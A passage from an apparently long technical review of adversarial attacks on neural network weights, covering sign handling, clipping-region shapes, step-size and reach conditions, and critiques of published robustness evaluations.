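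Some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are black in every picture, so the weights attached to them always have zero gradient. The +1 rule still moves these weights, but the change has no effect because it is multiplied by a pixel value of zero.

The value assigned to sign(0) matters most when each image has its own attack, but it could also affect a shared attack on a network with many units that are inactive for the whole dataset. PyTorch's sign function returns 0 for an input of 0, so someone who uses it to repeat the experiment of Tsai and colleagues would not be running the attack as written, and might measure a higher robust accuracy at the same radius. If Tsai and colleagues also used a standard library function, their published figures come from the same rule.

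### Signed against raw gradients

Researchers who attack images have questioned whether taking the sign is necessary. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) objects that it allows only a few update directions. With two pixels there are eight, including those in which one pixel doesn't change. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes several replacements that keep some information about the size of the gradient's components.

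Yang and colleagues tested the simplest replacement, the raw gradient with clipping after every step, and found it weaker than signed PGD. They attributed this to both the small steps and the clipping. When strong gradients push a pixel far past the boundary, clipping returns it to the boundary. A weak gradient in the opposite direction then moves it back inside, no matter how far the strong ones had pushed it.

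Their alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps an unclipped record δ of the total change and clips only the copy that it feeds to the network:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + α · ∇L( x + clip(δ(t)) )

If a pixel's recorded value is 5ε, the pixel now stays at the boundary until opposing gradients cancel the excess 4ε. The table shows results on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist PGD, with ε = 8/255 and the step size tuned separately for each method.

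| Update | Accuracy after 1 step | Accuracy after 7 steps | Pixel values at the boundary after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | 65.5% | 43.2% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient, clipped at every step | 58.7% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.7% | 42.9% | 70.6% |

RGD gave the lowest accuracy, but after seven steps it led the signed attack by only 0.3 points. Its lead after one step was much larger, although the signed attack started from a random point and the other two from the original image. At ε = 16/255, RGD was clearly ahead after a few steps, but the gap narrowed as the number of steps grew to 20. When Yang and colleagues used RGD for the first two steps of a strong 100-step attack, accuracy fell by at most 0.33 points.

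RGD still takes a sign when it clips. With a zero start, δ is α times the sum of all past gradients. Wherever δ exceeds the boundary, clipping replaces it with ε times its sign, which happened for 70.6% of the pixel values. Much of the improvement may therefore come from summing gradients over several steps, as momentum also does.

Other researchers still rescale each gradient entry but change the scale. The sign of an entry is the entry divided by its absolute value, so a signed step is a raw step with a separate step size of α/|gᵢ| for each pixel. Tao and colleagues point out that this step size grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero near a peak, which can make the attack jump back and forth across the peak. They prevent any pixel's step size from increasing during the attack. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) replaces the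 sign with a gradient scaled as in AdaGrad, a training method that divides each entry by the square root of the sum of its squared past values.

Tao and colleagues support their case with a signed attack whose success rate fell from 37.1% at 2 steps to 15.5% at 20 steps. But they computed the altered images on one network and tested them on another. More steps may have fitted the images too closely to the first network, so the fall does not show that the attack became worse at raising that network's loss. Weight PGD measures damage to the same network that supplies the gradients.

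No published experiment appears to have compared signed and raw gradients within the same box around a network's weights. The nearest evidence comes from training networks to withstand changes to their weights. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 reached higher test accuracy with ℓ2 steps than with signed (ℓ∞) steps. Zhang and colleagues also found ℓ2 better for image classifiers, but for translation ℓ∞ gave a BLEU score of 35.88, compared with 35.41 for ℓ2. These experiments changed the shape of the region as well as the step, and they measured the trained model's quality rather than the attack's strength.

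RGD would be easy to test directly, since it needs only one more stored copy of the weights. The image results suggest that it would improve little on the sign update over the 100 or 200 steps that Tsai and colleagues use. This is uncertain because gradient sizes may differ far more between layers than between pixels, and a single step size for the raw gradient would then work badly for some layers.

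## The clipping region: its shape and its size

The boxes in the earlier examples let every weight move by up to the same amount ε. Researchers have also used boxes that let larger weights move further, balls that limit the length of the whole change, and caps on how many weights may change. Robust accuracy is measured over one particular region, so the same network can have high robust accuracy for one region and low for another.

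For any clipping region, each attack step ends with a projection, which replaces the current change a = V − W with the nearest change the region allows.

| Region | Changes allowed | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute box | Each weight moves by at most ε | Clip each entry of a to between −ε and ε |
| Relative box | Each weight moves by at most a fraction ζ of its own size | Clip each entry to between −ζ and ζ times the weight's size |
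| ℓ2 ball | ‖a‖₂ ≤ ε | If a is too long, multiply it by ε/‖a‖₂ |
| Layer-scaled ball | ‖aₗ‖₂ ≤ γ‖Wₗ‖₂ in every layer l | Wherever aₗ is too long, multiply it by γ‖Wₗ‖₂/‖aₗ‖₂ |
| Sparse box | At most n weights move, each by at most ε | Keep the n largest entries of a, set the rest to zero, then clip |

"Nearest" here means nearest in Euclidean distance, even for a box. Zhang and colleagues point out that the nearest point in ℓ∞ distance is not always unique. If ε = 0.1 and a = (0.3, 0.05), every change (0.1, y) in the box is at ℓ∞ distance 0.2 from a, whereas the nearest in Euclidean distance is (0.1, 0.05).

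### The absolute box and the way a network is written

An absolute box suits errors whose size does not depend on the weight, such as those from rounding to evenly spaced levels. In the quantisation scheme described earlier, though, the spacing depends on the largest weight in each layer, so a box that covers the rounding errors needs a different ε for each layer.

A deeper problem with using a single ε for the whole network is that the result depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so we can multiply the unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing what the network computes.

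A network with one input, one ReLU unit and one output computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with weights (10, 0.1). Both give an output of 1 on an input of 1. If an attack can move each weight by up to ε = 0.1, it can lower that output to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from (1, 1) and to 9.9 × 0 = 0 from (10, 0.1). If each weight can instead move by up to 10% of its own size, the lowest output is 0.81 in both cases (0.9 × 0.9 and 9 × 0.09).

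Because of this dependence on scale, scaling up a network's weights can also make it look robust. Increasing the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 10) multiplies every output by 100, which doesn't change the ranking of classes in a classifier without biases. An attack with ε = 0.1 can then remove only 2% of the output instead of 19%. Büchel and colleagues remark that if the errors on a chip had the same spread for all weights, one could make a network robust simply by scaling up its weights.

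They tested this on two small networks with constant Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. Training pushed the weights of one network up to a magnitude of 2.0 and held those of the other at 0.2. The two did about equally well without noise, but only the network with growing weights became robust to noise. In a related experiment, nothing forced the weights to grow, but they still grew when the attack during training had a constant size, and did not grow when the attack scaled with the weights.

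Larger weights provide real robustness if a device adds the same noise to every weight and has room to store larger ones. They don't help against the rounding scheme above, because its spacing grows with the largest weight.

Batch normalisation makes the scale of the weights even more arbitrary. It standardises the mean and spread of each unit's output, so multiplying the weights just before it by 10 has practically no effect on the network, even without a compensating division later. The size of those weights depends largely on training settings such as weight decay. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different scores under an absolute box.

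### The relative box

The relative box of Büchel and colleagues has half-width ζ|W|, and the clipping line of the attack becomes

V ← min( max(V, W − ζ|W|), W + ζ|W| )

They chose it to match measurements on a chip that computes partly with analogue circuits. They used an oscilloscope to compare the weights the chip implemented with the values they had set. The errors were roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation proportional to the size of the weight. Rounding error in floating-point formats also scales with the weight. Rounding to the common 16-bit format changes an ordinary weight by at most about 0.05% of its size.

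The box only partly matches the chip because it stops at one standard deviation, and about 32% of normally distributed errors are larger than that. Büchel and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with roughly 500,000 weights, of which about 160,000 would typically lie outside the box on any one chip. Even so, the box contains much worse networks than chance produces. Random errors with a standard deviation of 70% of each weight's size left an ordinary network with an average accuracy of 36.9% on Fashion-MNIST, while the attack reduced it to 17.5% with a box of only 10%.

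A weight of exactly zero cannot change in a relative box, since its interval has no width. This matters for pruned networks, in which engineers have set many weights to zero to save memory. If the chip still has a physical component for each of those weights, leakage or noise may make the stored value slightly nonzero, and the attack does not cover that possibility. Biases often start training at zero, and the attack also cannot change any that stay there.

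Büchel and colleagues add a small constant to each weight's allowance in a formula for a related region. The same remedy here would give a box of half-width ζ|W| + c, which would let zero weights move by up to c. It would also bring back some of the dependence on scale, because c is an absolute amount.

For ζ below 1, no weight can change sign. At ζ = 1, every weight can reach zero, so the relative box has a natural upper limit that is the same for all networks. For an absolute box, the corresponding radius is the largest weight magnitude in the network.

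### Balls around the whole network or each layer

An ℓ2 ball limits the total length of the weight change but lets the attacker divide it among the weights. With a radius of 0.1, the attack could change one weight by 0.1 or a million weights by 0.0001 each. Hardware errors in different weights don't share a limit like this, so an ℓ2 ball is rarely a realistic model of a device's errors.

A ball is more natural in theory, because random noise with equal spread in every direction is easy to analyse. Zhang and colleagues use a ball to bound a network's error on new data. Their bound is the sum of the training error, the largest rise in that error within the ball, and a term that depends on the radius and the length of the weights. Shrinking the radius reduces the possible rise but, for small radii, increases the last term, so the smallest ball does not necessarily give the lowest bound. The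 proof assumes that the error is convex near the trained weights, which is not generally true of deep networks.

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, scale the ball to each layer. They perturb the weights while training networks to resist altered images. The length of the change to a layer can be at most a fraction γ of the length of that layer's weights. They chose this limit because weights differ in size from layer to layer, so no fixed limit suits them all, and because a ReLU network computes the same function if one layer is multiplied by 10 and the next divided by 10. With one weight per layer, as in the example above, their region is the same as the relative box, and γ = 0.1 gives 0.81 for both versions of the network.

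With more than one unit per layer, the layer-scaled ball solves only part of the problem, because we can also rescale a single unit. Suppose one input feeds two ReLU units through the weights (1, 1), and the output adds them with the weights (1, 1). An input of 1 gives an output of 2. Rescaling only the first unit turns the weights into (10, 1) and (0.1, 1) without changing the function. The table shows the lowest output that an attack can reach in each version.

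| Region | Original weights | One unit rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Relative box, ζ = 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Layer-scaled ball, γ = 0.1 | 1.62 | About 0 |

In the rescaled version, the large weight of 10 increases the norm of the first layer's weights, and with it the allowance for the whole layer. The attack uses nearly all of this allowance to reduce the other weight from 1 to 0. In the second layer, it reduces the weight of 0.1 to 0 in the same way.

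*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) sets one limit for the whole network, ‖a‖₂ ≤ γ‖W‖₂. This loses even the protection against rescaling whole layers. For the weights (1, 1), γ = 0.1 gives a radius of 0.14 and a lowest output of 0.81. Rescaling the weights to (10, 0.1) raises the radius to 1.0, and the attack can then take the second weight from 0.1 to about −0.9 and the output to about −9. Yu and colleagues also rescale the change to the full radius after every step, whereas a projection would leave a change shorter than the radius as it is.

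### Why Büchel and colleagues kept to a box

Büchel and colleagues object that a ball with one radius for a whole set of weights restricts the attack either too much or too little. A layer-scaled ball with γ = ζ contains the relative box, because moving every weight by a fraction ζ of its size gives a change of length ζ‖W‖₂. But the ball also allows much larger changes to individual weights. In a layer of 10,000 weights of 0.1 each, γ = 0.005 allows every weight to move by 0.5% of its size, or a single weight to move by 50%. A ball small enough to fit inside the relative box would be limited by the smallest weight in the layer, and would barely let the others move.

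The ℓ2 region that does match errors proportional to the weights is an ellipsoid:

Σ ( aᵢ / (ζ|Wᵢ|) )² ≤ 1

The clipping region is an ellipsoid, stretched along the axes of large weights and narrow along those of small ones. Projecting onto it is harder than projecting onto a ball, because the nearest point usually does not lie on the straight line to the centre, as it does for a ball. For example, if the ellipsoid extends 1 from its centre along one axis and 0.1 along the other, and the change in the weights is (1, 0.1), shrinking the change towards the centre gives (0.71, 0.07), whereas the nearest point is about (0.97, 0.02).

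No formula gives the nearest point directly. Its entries are aᵢsᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ), where sᵢ is the extent along axis i, and the attacker has to search for the λ that puts the point on the surface. To avoid the extra computation, Büchel and colleagues used only the box.

The search for λ needs only repeated passes over the weights, not new gradients. An attacker could also avoid this search by storing each change as a fraction of that weight's allowance, which turns the ellipsoid into a ball. Shrinking towards the centre would then be the correct projection in the new units, and the result would still satisfy the original limit.

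### A cap on the number of weights

Some faults affect only a few weights. Sun et al. and Zhang et al. therefore limit both the size of the change and the number of weights, n, that may change. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the solution to Sun et al.'s one-step attack is to move each of the n weights with the largest gradients by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The cap also makes it fairer to compare parts of a network, because at most n weights can change whether a layer has thousands or millions.

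The region is still a poor model of flipped bits. It lets any chosen weight move by any amount up to ε, whereas a flipped bit produces one specific change that depends on the number format and the bit's position.

The multi-step version, as Zhang and colleagues write it, does not specify how to break ties. A signed step moves every weight by α, and the projection then keeps the n largest changes. After one step from zero, all the changes are equally large (except where the gradient was zero), so the rule does not determine which to keep. The attack tends to keep the n weights it chooses first, because at the next step their changes can reach 2α, while any other weight has moved by only α. An implementer can avoid an arbitrary choice by breaking ties in favour of the largest gradients, as in the one-step attack.

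### Budgets for layers, biases and normalisation

A single ε for the whole network, as in the experiments of Tsai and colleagues, can be a much larger fraction of a typical weight in one layer than in another, even at the start of training. Glorot initialisation, a common rule that Büchel and colleagues use, draws each weight with a standard deviation of √(2/(inputs + outputs)). For the MNIST network of Tsai and colleagues, this gives 0.047 in the first layer and 0.22 in the last. A radius of 0.01 is then 21% of a typical weight in the first layer and 5% in the last.

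Separate budgets are useful when the layers face different errors. If an engineer stores one layer in 4 bits and another in 8, and the two layers have equal largest weights, the 4-bit layer needs a radius about 18 times as large. But separate budgets require choosing more values, each of which affects the score. A single ε is easier to report, but using one is equally a choice about how to divide the damage between layers.

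An evaluator can also restrict the attack to one layer by setting the budget to zero everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues did this with an English-to-Vietnamese translation model, changing at most 100 weights. BLEU fell from 30.64 to 16.54 when the attack could use the whole model and to 0.98 when it could use only the last decoder layer. The two attacks had different radii, 0.002 for the whole model and 0.01 for the layer. At equal radii, the worst case for the whole model would be at least as bad as the worst case for the layer, because attacks on the whole model include those that change only the last layer.

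Evaluators also differ in which parameters they attack. The MNIST networks of Tsai and colleagues have no biases, while Büchel and colleagues attack the convolution kernels and all the dense-layer parameters in their image classifier. Sun and colleagues compared parameter types by changing at most ten parameters at a time. The scales and shifts in normalisation layers were the most fragile in both ResNet-34 and a transformer. Convolutions were more fragile than fully connected layers, and embeddings and attention layers were relatively robust.

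Some parameters are probably more fragile than others because the network uses them more widely. A normalisation scale multiplies a whole channel of an image network, and a convolution applies the same filter at every position, while an embedding weight matters only when its word appears. Small size is unlikely to explain the fragility of normalisation scales, since they usually start at 1, well above most other weights, and a given ε is probably a smaller relative change for them. An evaluator who leaves these scales out of the perturbation may report a much higher robust accuracy at the same radius.

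Batch normalisation also stores running averages computed from its inputs. Most software updates these averages on every forward pass in training mode, even though they are not trained weights and have no gradient. Leaving that mode on therefore changes the network in ways that clipping does not limit.

### Typical radii

The table lists radii at which published attacks clearly damaged ordinarily trained networks. The figures from Sun and colleagues come from one-step attacks, and the others from multi-step attacks. Scores are accuracy, except for German–English translation, where they are BLEU.

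| Region | Network and task | Radius | Score before | Score after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute box | ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.0001 | 72.5% | 62.2% | Sun and colleagues |
| Absolute box | ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 94.3% | 36.1% | Sun and colleagues |
| Absolute box | ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 94.5% | 62.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Absolute box | Transformer, translation | 0.0005 | 35.32 | 24.89 | Zhang and colleagues |
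| Relative box | Small convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 91.4% | 17.5% | Büchel and colleagues |
| ℓ2 ball | ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 94.3% | 71.4% | Sun and colleagues |
| ℓ2 ball | ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 94.5% | 55.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ℓ2 ball | Transformer, translation | 0.3 | 35.32 | 19.13 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Sparse box, n = 100 | ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.3% | 44.8% | Sun and colleagues |
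| Sparse box, n = 100 | ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 94.5% | 12.8% | Zhang and colleagues |

Wu and colleagues train with γ from about 0.001 to 0.01 for the layer-scaled ball. A worst-case change clearly raises the loss of a trained network at γ = 0.005, whereas random changes have an obvious effect only at γ = 1, where their norm equals that of the weights.

Even for one type of region, the useful range of sizes depends on the network. The absolute box of 0.001 that ruined ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 had almost no effect on a recurrent language model that Sun and colleagues attacked in the same way. On MNIST, Tsai and colleagues attack networks at radii as small as 0.001 and train them to withstand radii of 0.01 and 0.05.

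The sizes of regions with different shapes have no common scale. ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, so moving each by 0.001, the limit of the box, makes a change of ℓ2 length 4.6, which is 23 times the ℓ2 radius of 0.2 in the table. But the ℓ2 ball allows a single weight to move by 0.2, which is 200 times the box's limit. Each region contains changes that the other excludes, so a result for one doesn't imply anything definite about the result for the other.

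Two regions can be compared firmly only when one lies inside the other, since the worst case in the larger region must then be at least as bad. The figures for ResNet-101 are inconsistent with this. A hundred changes of at most 0.0005 each have a combined ℓ2 length of at most 0.005, so they fit inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.02. Yet Zhang and colleagues report 94.0% accuracy after their attack in that ball and 12.8% after the sparse attack. Their translation results show the same pattern. Either the ℓ2 attack missed far worse networks within its region, or the sparse attack changed the weights by more than the stated limit. On the same dataset, Sun and colleagues found practically no loss of accuracy when they moved 100 weights of ResNet-34 by 1 each. Their attack took a single step on a different network, but their changes were more than a thousand times larger, which is reason enough not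 to rely on the sparse figure for ResNet-101 until someone reproduces it.

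## The step size and the number of steps

The clipping region sets the largest change an attack may make, but a badly tuned attack never gets that far. Starting from the trained weights, K steps of size α can move a weight by at most Kα, which is the attack's reach. Zhang and colleagues therefore require

Kα ≥ ε

Their argument holds for any norm. Each step adds at most α to the size of the change in the weights, and projection never makes the change larger, so its size after K steps is at most Kα. If Kα is smaller than ε, no weight can reach the boundary, so clipping never takes effect. The attack then tests a box of radius Kα, while the evaluator reports ε.

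### Steps that are too small

Suppose that ε = 0.01 and K = 100. The table assumes that a weight's gradient keeps the same sign until the weight arrives.

| Step size α | Reach in 100 steps | Steps from the trained value to the boundary | Steps from one boundary to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.005 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
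| 0.02 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With α = 0.0005, a weight reaches the boundary at step 20, which leaves 80 steps for weights whose gradients change sign. With α = 0.00005, no weight gets more than halfway to the boundary before the attack stops.

The resulting error can be large. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack reduced ResNet-101's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 92.7% at ε = 0.00002 and to 62.6% at ε = 0.00005. An evaluator who set ε to 0.00005 but used steps that could add up to only 0.00002 would probably have reported about 93%, which is about 30 points too high.

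Rounding can also cancel small steps. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 0.125 and 0.25 are about 0.00012 apart, and rounding cancels any step smaller than half that gap. With α = 0.00005, no weight larger than 0.125 would move, however many steps the attack took. Storing V in 32 bits during the attack avoids the problem.

### Weights that change direction

The reach condition is only a minimum, because a weight has no steps to spare when Kα = ε. A weight that takes its first r steps in the wrong direction has to retrace them, so it arrives 2r steps late. A weight that goes to the wrong boundary and then crosses to the other one travels 3ε.

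Batch noise also increases the number of steps a weight takes to reach the boundary. With α = 0.0005 and ε = 0.01, the weight in the earlier example, whose gradient is positive on 60% of the batches, takes about 100 steps, compared with 20 without noise. At 54%, it takes about 250. If positive and negative signs are equally likely, the weight's typical distance from its starting value after K steps is α√K, or 0.005 after 100 steps, and it takes about 400 steps on average to reach either boundary.

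Networks probably differ in how often their gradient entries change sign. Durgule attacked images and measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Early in the attack, the average was 0.758 for a network trained to resist changes of 0.1 and 0.198 for one trained to resist changes of 0.2. If the gradient entries are roughly normally distributed, about 23% of the signs change between steps at a similarity of 0.758, and about 44% at 0.198.

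This measurement was made on input gradients, and nobody seems to have published the same one for weight gradients. If weight gradients differ as much between networks, an attack whose steps can add up to only slightly more than the perturbation limit will fall further short of that limit on a network whose gradient signs change often, and that network will look more robust than it is.

### Steps that are too large

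When α is at least ε, the attack's first step already takes every weight with a nonzero gradient to the boundary, as a one-step attack does. When α is at least 2ε, the same is true of every later step. In the example, any α of 0.02 or more makes each weight jump between the two ends of its interval, and only the signs of the latest gradient matter:

V(t+1) = W + ε · sign(gradient at V(t))

Restricting the weights to the corners of the box may do no harm. With the other layers fixed, the cross-entropy is a convex function of the last layer's weights, and a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. The problem is that all the weights jump at once, each based on a gradient computed at the other weights' old values.

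A network with two weights shows how this can fail. The input is 1, a linear hidden unit multiplies it by v₁, and the score of a wrong class is v₁ · v₂. The attack starts from the trained weights (0.02, −0.012) and changes them to raise this score, with ε = 0.1. The gradient is (v₂, v₁), so each weight should move in the direction of the other's sign.

| Step | Weights, α = 0.2 | Score | Weights, α = 0.005 | Score |
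|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.020, −0.012) | −0.00024 | (0.020, −0.012) | −0.00024 |
| 1 | (−0.080, 0.088) | −0.00704 | (0.015, −0.007) | −0.00011 |
| 2 | (0.120, −0.112) | −0.01344 | (0.010, −0.002) | −0.00002 |
| 3 | (−0.080, 0.088) | −0.00704 | (0.005, 0.003) | 0.00002 |
| 26 | (0.120, −0.112) | −0.01344 | (0.120, 0.088) | 0.01056 |

With α = 0.2, the attack alternates forever between two corners, and the wrong class scores lower at both than it did before the attack. With α = 0.005, the second weight becomes positive at step 3, and then both weights rise together to the best corner. The reach condition requires only 20 steps here, but the attack takes 26 because v₁ decreases for three steps and takes three more to return to where it started.

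Batch noise also weakens the attack more when the steps are large. In a long attack, again with ε = 0.01, the weight whose gradient is positive on 60% of the batches is on average 0.009 above its trained value if α = 0.0005, and 0.0038 above it if α = 0.005. With α = 0.02 the average is 0.002, because the weight is at the wrong end of its interval 40% of the time. If the loss is close to linear, the damage from this weight shrinks in the same proportion.

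### Published step-size rules

When Zhang and colleagues attack weights during training, they usually set α = 1.5ε/K, which lets a weight move ε/4 in the wrong direction and still reach the correct boundary. They try only one to three steps, so each step is large relative to ε. With K = 2, α is 0.75ε, so a weight ends at the boundary if its gradient keeps its sign and returns to its starting value if the sign changes.

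They don't report α for the attacks they use to test the trained networks, so readers cannot check whether those attacks met the paper's own condition. Their ℓ2 attack on ResNet-101 did little damage, although the ball contained far worse networks according to their sparse results. The attack may have done so little because its steps could not take it far enough.

Büchel and colleagues set each weight's step size to its maximum change in the relative box divided by the number of steps, so α = ζ|W|/K. A step size that grows with the weight suits this region. With ζ = 10% and a fixed α of 0.0005, a weight of 0.5 would need 100 steps to reach its boundary, while a weight of 0.002 would jump from one end of its interval to the other every time the step changed direction.

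This rule is weak because the steps add up to exactly one allowance. A weight that starts at its trained value and takes eight steps up and two down ends at 60% of its allowance. Raising K does not help, because α shrinks as K grows, so 80 steps up and 20 down also end at 60%. The random start changes these positions slightly. If Büchel and colleagues tested their networks with the same rule, steps that added up to more than one allowance might have lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST below the 17.50% they report.

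Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the step size α instead. They attack the weights and input images of an MNIST classifier together, in 100 steps of 0.0005 for each weight and 0.01 for each pixel. These steps can move a weight by up to 0.05 and a pixel by up to 1, the whole range of pixel values. Spare steps are especially useful in a joint attack, because changes to the images can reverse the sign of a weight's gradient.

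For attacks on inputs, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100. They chose the factor 2.5 so that the attack could reach the boundary from any starting point in the region and still move along it. A pixel may need to change by as much as 2ε, from one end of its interval to the other.

The table compares the rules for an attack that starts at the centre of the box. The last column shows how far a weight or pixel can move in the wrong direction and still reach the opposite boundary after reversing.

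| Rule | Attack on | Total reach | Wrong-way travel allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance divided by K (Büchel and colleagues) | Weights | One allowance | None |
| 1.5ε/K (Zhang and colleagues) | Weights | 1.5ε | 0.25ε |
| 2.5ε/K (Mądry and colleagues) | Inputs | 2.5ε | 0.75ε |
| 0.25ε for 20 steps (Durgule) | Inputs | 5ε | ε |
| 0.0005 for 100 steps, at ε = 0.01 (Tsai and colleagues, joint attack) | Weights | 5ε | ε |

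### One step size for a whole accuracy curve

An accuracy curve covers many radii, and a fixed α amounts to a different attack at each one. With α = 0.0005 and K = 100, the attack changes character along the curve:

| Radius ε | α as a multiple of ε | Steps to the boundary | Reach as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5 | 1 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 2 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
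| 0.1 | 0.005 | 200 | 0.5 |

At the smallest radius, the weights jump from corner to corner. At 0.05, only weights whose gradients never change sign reach the boundary, and they do so at the last step. Beyond 0.05, clipping has no effect, so an attack that uses the same images in the same order returns the same weights at every larger radius. The accuracy curve then flattens, and the area under it rises for a reason unrelated to the network.

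Zhang and colleagues advise increasing α with ε. Setting α to a fixed fraction of ε and keeping K constant lets the attack move the same distance, relative to the size of the box, at every point of the curve. When layers have separate budgets, their step sizes should scale in the same way. If one layer's radius is 18 times another's, as in the example with 4-bit and 8-bit layers, its step size should be 18 times as large.

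Tsai and colleagues plot such curves for their attack on weights alone. They do not state α, but a lower bound can be estimated from the scores. The ordinary MNIST network scored slightly lower at ε = 0.02 than at ε = 0.01. If both runs used the same α and the same images in the same order, they could differ only after some weight had moved by more than 0.01. Moving that far within the 200 steps of their main experiments requires an α above 0.00005.

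This lower limit does not settle whether the attack could move the weights far enough. A network that Tsai and colleagues trained with their own loss scored 39.87% at ε = 0.008 and still 39.57% at ε = 0.02. It is odd that a radius 2.5 times as large does almost no further damage when the network has so much accuracy left to lose. The network may really be that robust, but the curve would look similar if most weights had run out of steps or the search had got stuck. Tsai and colleagues report similar results with 100 and 200 steps. That is reassuring about how the networks rank, but a search that is stuck after 100 steps may well still be stuck after 200.

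### Step-size tests from 2026

Recent tests of the step size have used attacks on inputs. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) investigated why PGD did less damage than the one-step fast gradient sign method in their earlier work. They attacked a small neural network that classifies records of network traffic as harmless or malicious, with each of its 43 input features rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

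The table compares ten-step PGD at five step sizes by the accuracy averaged over evenly spaced radii from 0 to 0.30. A lower average means a stronger attack. The table also gives each attack's reach and how many of the nine nonzero radii lie within it.

| Attack | α | Reach | Radii within reach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | ε | ε | 9 | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.776 |
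| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 | 0.674 |

The reach condition explains the whole pattern. PGD was stronger than the one-step attack when it could reach every radius, and weaker when it could not.

Rajhans and Khawarev give a different explanation of the effect, but it is wrong. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, a third of the largest radius, 0.30. They treat the steps as adding up to the full 0.30 and conclude that PGD recovers its full strength there. Clipping moves a value that has overshot the boundary exactly onto it, contrary to their claim that clipping keeps the attack from ever reaching the boundary at small radii. The same arithmetic applies to pixels and weights, so the effect is not specific to rescaled tabular data, although they suggest it is.

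They recommend setting α = ε/K at each radius. This would fix the shortfall for features whose gradients keep their sign, but like the rule of Büchel and colleagues, it leaves no spare distance for features whose gradients change sign. Their own results favour longer steps. The attack was slightly stronger at α = 0.10 than at α = 0.05, even though a step of 0.10 is three times the smallest radius and a third of the largest. However, the gap of 0.005 comes from a single run on one small network, so it is weak evidence of how large a step can safely be.

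Durgule's attack on images had a reach of 5ε, and its loss levelled off before the last of its 20 steps at both radii tested. So 20 steps with ample reach can be enough for an input attack on a small network. An attack on weights may need more steps, particularly if each step uses a new batch of images, because changing the batch adds noise that an attack on one fixed image does not have.

### Shrinking steps, restarts and the best iterate

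With a constant α, a weight with a noisy gradient keeps moving after it reaches its boundary. The weight whose gradient is positive on 60% of the batches ends up two steps short of its boundary on average, which is 0.001 when α = 0.0005. If the attack then continues with α = 0.0001, the average gap falls to 0.0002. The loss can also be highest inside a weight's interval, for example when a ReLU unit switches on or off. In that case, smaller steps reduce the jumping across the peak that Tao and colleagues describe.

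Shrinking the steps too early limits how far the attack can move the weights. If the attack halves α after every step, each weight moves less than twice the first step in total, however many steps the attack takes. If α starts at 0.0005, no weight can move by more than 0.001, a tenth of the radius in the example. It is safer to keep α constant until the loss levels off and then reduce it.

Restarts from random points help when different starts lead the attack to different results. They also require the steps to cover more distance, since a weight may begin at the wrong end of its interval and need to travel 2ε. If the starting points are uniform over the box and Kα is exactly ε, half the weights cannot reach the end that the gradient steps move them toward.

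In *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack the inputs of an intrusion detector and vary both α and the number of steps by up to 10% between restarts. The reach can therefore be anywhere from 81% to 121% of its usual value. This does no harm if the usual reach is several times ε, but if it is exactly ε, some runs will fall short.

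After several restarts of a shared weight attack, the evaluator should keep the one set of weights with the lowest overall accuracy. Keeping the worst result for each image, as Durgule does, is correct for attacks on inputs but not for a shared weight attack. Suppose that two restarts each leave 70% accuracy but break different images. Taking the worst result for each image would give 40%, which is the accuracy under a per-example attack that can use different weights for each image, not the accuracy of either set of weights.

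Within a single run, keeping the most damaging weights instead of the last ones also limits the harm from an α that is too large, because a run that jumps between good and bad corners will still return a good one. This takes almost no extra computation when each gradient uses the whole test set, since computing the gradient already produces the network's predictions. With batches, the evaluator needs an extra pass over the test set to measure the damage, and might make one every ten steps.

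A larger box contains every smaller one, so an accuracy curve should never rise with ε. If it does, the search at the larger radius missed more damaging weights that the search at the smaller radius had found. Tsai and colleagues report such a rise for a network they trained by attacking its weights, which scored 10% at ε = 0.001 and 14% at ε = 0.008. The evaluator can repair the curve by carrying the most damaging weights found so far to the next radius, but should also search again there with better settings.

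### Choosing and checking the settings

No single pair of α and K suits every network and radius, so an evaluator has to search for good settings. The following procedure starts from the trained weights and uses the cross-entropy loss.

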